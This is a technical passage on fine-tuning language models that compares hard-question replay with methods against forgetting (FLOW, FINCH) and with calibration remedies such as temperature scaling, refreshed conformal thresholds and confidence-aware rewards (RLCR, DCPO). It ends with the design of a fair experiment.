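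*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) later identified confident errors as the main cause of forgetting. These occur at tokens to which the model gives a low probability while being sure of a different one. Excluding these tokens from the loss greatly reduced forgetting. This is a problem for hard-question replay, because confident errors are the ones it is most meant to correct.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, relate forgetting to the loss of the whole batch. For plain gradient descent, they prove that the rise in loss on earlier tasks from one step is at most

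$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the batch's average loss, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If ordinary questions have an average loss of 0.1 and hard ones 1.6, filling a quarter of the batch with hard questions raises $L$ to 0.475. The square root then rises by a factor of 2.2, so the learning rate would have to fall by more than half to keep the first term unchanged. This is an upper limit and doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

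The FINCH method sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, up to a cap, where $L$ is a running average of recent losses. Hard questions keep their full share of the batch, but the model takes smaller steps while the loss is high. Over six combinations of model and task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by a total of 61.9 points, while FINCH lowered them by 3.9.

To detect forgetting, a trainer needs to run tests from several areas unrelated to the new task before and after fine-tuning. If scores fall, the trainer can first try mixing in some general training data, since even random examples reduced the drop in Jin and Ren's experiments by 38% to 66%. Without such data, the trainer can lower the learning rate while replay is on. Tighter gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update's gradient, is less promising. When Prashant and colleagues reduced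 the limit a hundredfold for Qwen3-4B, the average drop in general test scores shrank only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

### The case for repeating easy questions instead

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, make the strongest case for the opposite policy. Their method, FLOW, gives each training example the weight

$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

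where $\ell_i$ is the original model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example with no loss has a weight of 1, one at the median 0.37, and one at three times the median 0.05. The weights stay fixed throughout training.

For the four invented questions used earlier, FLOW's weights are 0.68, 0.72, 0.20 and 0.20, whereas the rule in *Operon-S1* gave 0.59, 0.58, 0.89 and 1.78. The fourth question, which has the confidently wrong answer, gets the most weight under *Operon-S1* but very little under FLOW.

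Sanyal and colleagues analyse the method in a linear model. Let $e$ be the difference between the original parameters and those that fit the new task. An example has a high original loss when its features point along $e$, so FLOW plays down the examples that most clearly contradict the original model. In the simplest version, where the features are independent and have equal variance, ordinary training at a suitable learning rate closes the whole gap in one step. FLOW at a comparable rate leaves this fraction of it after $K$ steps:

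$$(1-\mu^2)^K, \qquad \mu^2 = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 2\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

With $\tau$ at the median loss, $\mu^2$ is about 0.19, so 81% of the gap remains after one step and 13% after ten. FLOW slows the move away from the original model but doesn't prevent it, so its benefit depends on stopping training in time. Reversing the sign in the weighting rule favours high-loss examples and speeds up the move. At $\tau = 4\lVert e\rVert^2$, for example, it doubles the speed along $e$ relative to other directions. Sanyal and colleagues also expect weighting towards hard examples to encourage forgetting, though they don't test this.

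They fine-tuned two small language models on 395,000 mathematics examples and measured accuracy, in percent, on school mathematics and three kinds of general test:

| Model and training | School mathematics | Common sense | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
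| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 26.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| FLOW | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

Models fine-tuned with FLOW scored about one point lower in mathematics than those with ordinary fine-tuning, but kept most of the performance that ordinary fine-tuning lost. With FLOW, the image classifier ResNet-50 lost 3 points on its original task, compared with 42 under ordinary fine-tuning, but its average accuracy on the new tasks was 5.5 points lower.

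Some of FLOW's benefit for language models may come from its lower learning rate. Sanyal and colleagues chose the rate that gave each method its best mathematics score, and FLOW's was half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Gemma with a simple penalty on moving away from the original parameters, also at half the rate, gave general test scores close to FLOW's (57.0, 48.4 and 24.8) and a slightly better mathematics score. All the runs used one seed.

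FLOW works less well when the hard material is what the model needs to learn. When Sanyal and colleagues weighted single tokens instead of whole examples, Gemma scored 23.7% on school mathematics, below its score before fine-tuning. Prashant and colleagues tested the standard version, which weights whole examples, on facts about 200 fictional authors that no model could have known. Llama-3-8B reached 76.0% with FLOW and 83.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. FLOW also caused more forgetting (12.2 points against 9.0).

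### Preserving abilities and preserving calibration

A model keeps its abilities if it still correctly answers the questions it could answer before. It stays calibrated if its confidence still matches its accuracy, even if its accuracy has changed. Doubling every logit would leave the model's preferred answers unchanged but could make it badly overconfident. If a model's accuracy and confidence on history questions both fell from 80% to 50%, it would have forgotten much of the history it knew without becoming overconfident.

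Limiting forgetting and preserving calibration can call for opposite training data. FLOW favours questions that the original model finds easy, which resemble the known questions that inflated confidence in the CogCalib experiments by Wang and colleagues. But if the original model is well calibrated, staying close to it can serve both aims. EUA-Cal relies on this when it anchors a model to its early predictions.

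Prashant and colleagues measured both outcomes after teaching Qwen3-4B about the fictional authors. They asked the model to state its confidence in its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The Brier scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Change on general tests | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
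| Ordinary | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 | −11.7 | +12.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Ignoring the hardest tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |

FINCH shows the difference between the aims most clearly, because it preserved performance on the general tests while the Brier score worsened by 9.1 points. If 2.6% of answers had gone from right to wrong and every confidence had stayed the same, the score would have risen by at most 2.6 points, so most of the rise probably has another source. One possible cause is that FINCH raises the learning rate as the loss falls, which is when further training on familiar questions mainly adds confidence, but Prashant and colleagues don't test this.

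FLOW's Brier score worsened slightly less than that of ordinary fine-tuning, so favouring easy examples did not visibly add to the harm to calibration. But the Brier score also reflects accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning lost more of it. These scores also use confidences stated by the model, whereas Wang and colleagues used token probabilities. The conflict between the two policies is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Forgetting and calibration alone are not enough to judge a method, as the last row shows. Ignoring the hardest tokens caused the least forgetting and preserved calibration best, but the model's accuracy on the new facts barely rose from the 53.5% it had before training.

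### Memorising the repeated questions

A run of 10,000 updates with 32 questions per batch makes 320,000 draws. At a replay share of 25%, 80,000 of these are replays, so each question in a pool of 500 hard ones is replayed 160 times. If the whole training set has 10,000 questions, ordinary sampling adds another 24 exposures, and the model sees each hard question 184 times, nearly eight times as often as any other. With eight replays per batch, each hard question has been replayed ten times by update 625, only 6% of the way through the run.

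The cap proposed earlier, two extra copies per epoch, would reduce the 160 replays to 64 and the replay share to 10%, which is still a lot of repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that earlier research found that repetition reliably increases memorisation and that larger models need fewer repeats.

Memorisation doesn't always hurt accuracy. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on 400 long worked solutions for 128 epochs. This model beat the same model trained for one epoch on 51,200 solutions by 12 to 26 percentage points on hard mathematics and science questions, with no additional forgetting. The gains levelled off once the model had fully memorised the solutions. Repeating short answers 160 times still looks risky for calibration, because a multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, whereas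 a long solution contains many reasoning steps to learn from. The gains are also in accuracy, and confidence can rise faster than accuracy in the same run.

The best check for memorisation is a second set of hard questions, selected the same way but never used for training. If the model gets 99% of the replayed questions right but only 35% of the held-out ones, it has mostly memorised answers. The quickest remedy is to cap the number of copies of each question. Finding more hard questions is better where possible, because 80,000 replays spread over 8,000 questions would repeat each one only ten times.

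### Variation between checkpoints and seeds

A small hard set adds a kind of noise that longer training can't remove. Imagine choosing $n$ hard questions at random from all the similar ones that could have been in the dataset, then making $K$ random draws from those $n$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient between hard questions and the model is held fixed, the average gradient over the draws has a variance of about

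$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With eight replays in a batch, $1/K$ is 0.125. The $1/n$ term adds only 0.002 to that for a set of 500 questions, but 0.05, a 40% increase, for a set of 20. Over 1,000 batches, $1/K$ shrinks to almost nothing while $1/n$ stays the same, so the oddities of those 20 questions keep pushing the model in the same direction. If a new seed changes the scoring model and therefore the choice of questions, that direction changes too, and the runs can produce different final models.

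Hard questions also have larger gradients. In the earlier example, the push on the correct answer's logit was 0.7 for a hard question and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If 5% of the dataset is hard, replay at a 25% share raises the hard fraction of the draws to about 29%. This increases the variance of the push from a randomly drawn question from 0.017 to 0.074. Random sampling also makes batches uneven, because a batch of 32 typically contains about 5 to 11 replays. Putting exactly eight replays in every batch removes that source of noise and has no drawback, so it is the first adjustment to make.

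The trainer can test whether the hard set is too small by comparing two groups of repeated runs. Runs in the first group use the same hard questions in different orders, while each run in the second uses a new hard set chosen by a different scoring model. If final ECE varies much more in the second group, the remedy is a larger hard set. Large swings between checkpoints within a single run may instead occur because ambiguous questions enter and leave the hard set each time the trainer updates the scores. A smaller replay weight should reduce those swings.

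### Signs of trouble

| Symptom | Likely cause | First adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions do worse than in an equally long run without replay | too few ordinary draws | lower the replay share |
| One answer becomes far too common | a one-sided hard set | add similar questions with other answers |
| Scores fall on unrelated tests | large updates from high-loss questions | mix in general data, or lower the learning rate during replay |
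| Unrelated test scores hold, but confidence exceeds accuracy | the method limits forgetting but not confidence | correct calibration separately |
| Replayed questions are right, but untouched hard ones are wrong | memorisation | cap the copies, then find more questions |
| The model keeps getting the same replayed questions wrong | wrong labels, or questions beyond the model's ability | check a sample by hand |
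| Confidence falls below accuracy | too much replay, especially of ambiguous questions | stop replay |
| ECE swings between checkpoints | uneven batches or a changing hard set | fix the number of replays per batch, then lower their weight |
| ECE varies between seeds mainly when the hard set changes | too few hard questions | enlarge the hard set |

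## Comparing oversampling with simpler remedies

Instead of oversampling hard questions, a trainer can rescale the finished model's probabilities or make confidence part of the training objective. Experiments have measured how well both work, so oversampling has to outperform them as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before turning the logits into probabilities:

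$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of option $j$. The trainer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled held-out questions. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The most probable option stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions, all with confidence 0.9, and gets 750 right. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. That matches the accuracy, so the fitted temperature is 2, and the ECE falls from 0.15 to zero.

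Now suppose half of these questions are about history, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 55% of the time.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for every answer, as the model gave it | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for every answer, after temperature scaling | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for history and 0.55 for chemistry | 0 | 0.148 | 0.77 |

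Temperature scaling removes the overall overconfidence, but the model's confidence scores still don't separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. Here that failure adds more to the Brier score than the overconfidence did. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in history. Oversampling could have an advantage here because training on extra chemistry questions might help with both problems.

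Temperature scaling never changes how answers rank by confidence when every question has two options, but it can change the ranking slightly when there are more. Suppose a model gives its answer to one four-option question a probability of 0.62 and splits the rest evenly among the other options. On another four-option question, it gives its answer 0.60 and nearly all the rest to one other option. At $T = 2$, the two confidences become about 0.42 and 0.53, so the second answer now ranks higher.

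In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low, which works only if the confidences mostly rank correct answers above wrong ones. For three image networks, temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) but barely improved the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved it most, but took five times as much training compute.

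Temperature scaling takes very little compute. A run of three epochs over 10,000 questions makes 30,000 draws. Scoring 2,000 held-out questions once takes about as much compute as 670 of those draws, or 2% of the run, and the search for $T$ then uses the saved logits. Gated replay at a 20% share adds far more: 25% for the extra draws if the trainer keeps all the ordinary ones, 11% for scoring the training questions once, and 13% for the gate's checks. A badly fitted temperature is also easy to replace, whereas correcting a bad replay schedule requires training again.

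Temperature scaling also changes which checkpoint to keep. Berta and colleagues recommend the epoch with the lowest validation loss *after* scaling. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than picking the epoch by ordinary validation loss and then scaling. On tabular data, it helped in most cases with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were less clear. A model that has become overconfident may still be getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and this rule lets the trainer keep a later checkpoint that includes those gains.

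### Coverage and refreshed thresholds

Some applications need a short list of plausible answers instead of a probability. A prediction set contains every answer whose score, $-\log p$, is at or below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer.

To aim for 90% coverage, the trainer sets aside $m$ labelled questions, computes the score of each right answer, and uses the $\lceil 0.9(m+1) \rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. With 200 questions, that is the 181st smallest. If new questions come from the same source and the model hasn't trained on any of the set-aside questions, coverage will be at least 90% on average.

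This guarantee no longer holds once the model changes. With a threshold of 3.0, the set includes answers with a probability of at least 0.05. Suppose the model gives wrong answer B a probability of 0.90 and right answer A 0.06, so A is in the set. If more fine-tuning changes these to 0.97 and 0.02, A drops out of the set, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed because it answers B both times.

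*Continual Calibration* measured changes in coverage and accuracy in five models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on one task after another for three epochs per task. Over seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, average coverage fell by 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. On one sequence, shifts in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage changes, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy.

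Some of the accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B got 30% right on a task with three possible answers, which is about chance, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The coverage figures are also hard to reconcile. In the one run reported task by task, this model's mean coverage ended the sequence at 93%, slightly higher than at the start. Yet for the same model and sequence, coverage fell by an average of 15 points across three seeds, with typical standard deviations of only 1 to 3 points. The effect is plausible, but its size needs independent confirmation.

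The paper's remedy is to store some questions from each task and refit that task's threshold after every round of fine-tuning. The next table compares remedies for Llama-3 8B on the most varied sequence.

| Remedy | Coverage loss, in points |
|---|---|
| None, old threshold | 33.1 |
| Random replay of earlier training examples | 22.8 |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 |
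| One new threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New threshold for each task, 200 stored questions | 1.8 |

The loss fell from 4.8 points with 50 stored questions per task to 0.6 points with 1,000. A shared threshold does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only on the mixture of tasks, so coverage can be 98% on one task and 82% on another.

The "calibration replay" method in *Continual Calibration* only recomputes the scores of stored questions and moves the threshold. It never trains the model on those questions, as oversampling would, so it leaves the model's answers, token probabilities, ECE and AUROC unchanged. The method's lead over temperature scaling is unsurprising, because calibration replay sets coverage directly while temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy.

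The random replay result is more relevant to oversampling because replay also returns training examples to later batches. Storing 5% of the earlier training data for replay reduced the accuracy loss by about 80%, from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but reduced the coverage loss by only 31%. Nine other methods for preventing forgetting left similar coverage losses, of about 23 to 30 points. Replay therefore preserved the model's knowledge much better than the scale of its probabilities. The replayed examples were chosen at random, though, and replaying ones the model had answered wrongly might give a different result.

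### Choosing questions for the calibration set

How well a temperature or threshold works depends on the questions used to fit it, so hard questions may be useful for fitting even if repeating them in training isn't. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy) on five language models and three sets of mathematics questions. As few as 50 calibration questions reduced ECE substantially, and the hardest set needed the fewest.

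This is probably because errors reveal overconfidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a school-level set, and 35% on the harder GSMHard. A random sample of 50 questions from each set would contain about 9 errors for GSM8K and 32 for GSMHard. Ma, Schell and colleagues suggest that sampling more of the wrongly answered questions could make calibration sets more efficient, but leave this for future work.

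Such a sample needs a correction. In the two-option example above, the model had 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, all at confidence 0.9. If the trainer counts every wrong answer twice, accuracy in the calibration set falls to 750/1,250, or 60%. The fitted temperature then rises from 2 to 5.4, which lowers the model's confidence to 0.60 in answers that are right 75% of the time. Giving each copy of an error half the weight in the fit restores the correct temperature. Oversampling errors also saves no labelling, because the trainer needs the labels to find them. The trainer would do better to label extra questions from topics where the model often fails, and then weight each topic by its natural share.

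Experiments confirm that the mix of easy and hard questions used to fit a calibrator affects the result. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) varied the ratio of wrong to right answers in an image classifier's calibration set, which changed its ECE on an ordinary test set. When Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted a temperature to Llama's answers on the harder GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, ECE rose by 0.213. Fitting on GSM8K and applying the temperature to GSMHard lowered ECE by 0.083. For Qwen3-4B, a temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly improved calibration on GSM8K, but isotonic regression made it much worse.

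### Rewarding accurate confidence

Rescaling can't help much when a model's confidence is nearly the same for every answer. Several methods therefore reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR. The reward is close to the one Liu and Wang used for separate factual claims.

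If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. An answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average with a stated confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 with a confidence of 1. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

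Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
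| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness only, the ECE equals the error rate, 37%, and the AUROC is 0.50. The model must have been stating almost complete confidence in every answer, which leaves almost no variation in confidence for temperature scaling to adjust. RLCR fixed this and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, though its ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. The reward mattered more than the prompt. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to analyse its uncertainty, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

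On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples before RLCR lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting.

### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes the two goals interfere. They prove that the gradients for the two goals point in partly opposite directions when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. In that case, making right responses more likely raises the model's average confidence, and lowering its average confidence makes right responses less likely.

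Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens. The confidence tokens get a separate reward,

$$R_c = -\,\bigl|\,c - \lambda \bar z - (1-\lambda)\,z\,\bigr|,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $z$ is the correctness of this response and $\bar z$ is the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. The table averages over five sets of competition-style mathematics questions, with Qwen3-8B.

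| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR's accuracy is 3.9 points lower than in the first row but only 0.9 points lower than in the second, where the model also has to state its confidence. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, RLCR scored 32.8% against 40.0% for correctness-only training, a difference of about two problems. The loss was clearer in code generation, where accuracy on one benchmark fell from 32.0% to 26.7% with RLCR but only to 31.4% with DCPO. Separate rewards therefore look worthwhile, though the evidence for a large conflict is mixed.

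The absolute error in DCPO's reward can encourage overconfidence. If six of eight responses are right and $\lambda = 0.5$, the confidence targets are 0.875 for right responses and 0.375 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always reporting the median target, 0.875, although only 75% are right. With squared error, it would do best by reporting the mean, 0.75. In the experiments, using only the group's share of right answers as the target avoided this bias but gave a higher ECE (0.209), so the bias probably isn't the main source of the remaining error.

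### Training the probability of the decision

Yaldiz and colleagues measured token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Reasoning models gave the final decision token a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled responses, whether or not the decision was correct. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for another answer usually flipped the decision, and the new decision was just as confident. The final token mostly copied the conclusion of the reasoning. As with stated confidence, ordinary reinforcement learning therefore has almost no moderately confident responses to reward.

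The method keeps the usual reward for the reasoning but trains the decision token with cross-entropy. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if it is right, and equal probabilities for all the options if it is wrong. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on 500 CommonsenseQA questions. OpenBookQA was used only for testing.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
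|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |

On CommonsenseQA, training with the new objective gave accuracy 1.4 points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was 2.7 points. Accuracy on the other datasets was mostly equal or better.

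The objective also builds in some overconfidence. If a share $a$ of the decisions are right and the model can't tell which, the best probability for a decision among $K$ options is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}.$$

With two options and 90% accuracy, this is 0.95. Qwen3-8B was 88.5% accurate on a two-option content-moderation task, for which the formula predicts an excess of about 0.06, and the measured ECE was 0.07. A target based on the observed success rate would avoid this excess.

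Supervised fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on both datasets used for training, for all three model sizes. The runs were too short to rule out later decay, but they show that the reinforcement learning methods mainly correct miscalibration that supervised training may not cause. If a supervised run does become overconfident, EUA-Cal and CogCalib are closer alternatives than the reinforcement learning methods, because they limit confidence through the loss.

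Beyond some point, better performance and good calibration may also conflict. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, study models that became overconfident after training on human preferences. They distinguish a "calibratable" regime, where fine-tuning can restore calibration without hurting performance, from a "non-calibratable" regime, which models enter as they are fine-tuned further for performance. For the second regime, they add an ECE penalty to the loss.

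### A fair test of oversampling

Nobody appears to have compared hard-question replay with these cheaper remedies. The following design would do so for supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | What the trainer does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | draws questions evenly to the last step | how much calibration decays |
| Early stopping | keeps an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run | whether shorter training is enough |
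| Random replay | repeats a fixed random set of questions | the effect of repetition alone |
| Constant hard replay | repeats wrongly answered questions throughout | the effect of selecting errors |
| Gated hard replay | repeats them only while the gate is open | the effect of timing |

Every run except early stopping should have the same number of updates, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Random replay has to repeat a fixed set, because fresh random draws from the whole dataset would be ordinary training. The set should match the hard one in size, topics, correct answers and number of repeats. Constant replay should use the gated runs' average replay share. Otherwise, gated replay could look better only because it repeats fewer questions.

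The trainer then evaluates each model with and without temperature scaling, fitting a new temperature each time. Scaling can reverse which model does better. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify satellite images with different learning-rate schedules. After 50 epochs, the one of two schedules with the lower loss before temperature scaling had the higher loss after it. On another image dataset, with about 40% wrong labels, the best temperature rose during training, so a temperature fitted to an early checkpoint would have been too low for a later one.

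This requires three held-out sets: one for the gate and the early-stopping checkpoint, one for fitting the temperatures, and one for the final test. Temperatures fitted on the gating set would be too low, because the gap measured on that set is biased downwards.

Five seeds would require only 20 training runs, since early stopping reuses the ordinary run and temperature scaling needs no training. The trainer compares methods within each seed. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between two methods excludes zero if that average is more than about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences across seeds. With three seeds, it must be more than about 2.5 times.

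The most informative result is the Brier score after temperature scaling, together with accuracy and AUROC. If hard replay beats ordinary training before scaling but not after, it has only lowered overall confidence, which temperature scaling does with far less compute. If it is still better after scaling, it has improved something temperature scaling can't, such as accuracy or how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If random replay does just as well, selecting errors added nothing. A second test set of unfamiliar questions would show whether any benefit remains when the fitted temperature no longer suits the data.

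### Why the test needs the natural mix

The final test must use a question mix without oversampling, because repeating the questions a model gets wrong makes it look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Counting each of the 20 wrong answers twice gives 80 right out of 120, which lowers accuracy to 66.7% and makes the model look overconfident by 13 points. Counting each wrong answer 3.5 times, as the replay cap allows, would lower accuracy to 53% and raise the apparent overconfidence to 27 points.

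A test set with the same mix would hide the miscalibration that oversampling causes, which would bias the comparison towards oversampling. In the earlier 80/20 example, drawing the minority answers twice as often lowered the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.67. That model would look perfectly calibrated on the doubled test set but would be underconfident by 13 points on new questions.

Results on hard questions are worth reporting separately, but how the questions are chosen can bias those results. If the tester selects questions that the ordinary model got wrong, that model scores zero by construction, and no other model can do worse. A separate scoring model should choose the hard subset before the comparison begins, and every method should be tested on the same questions.
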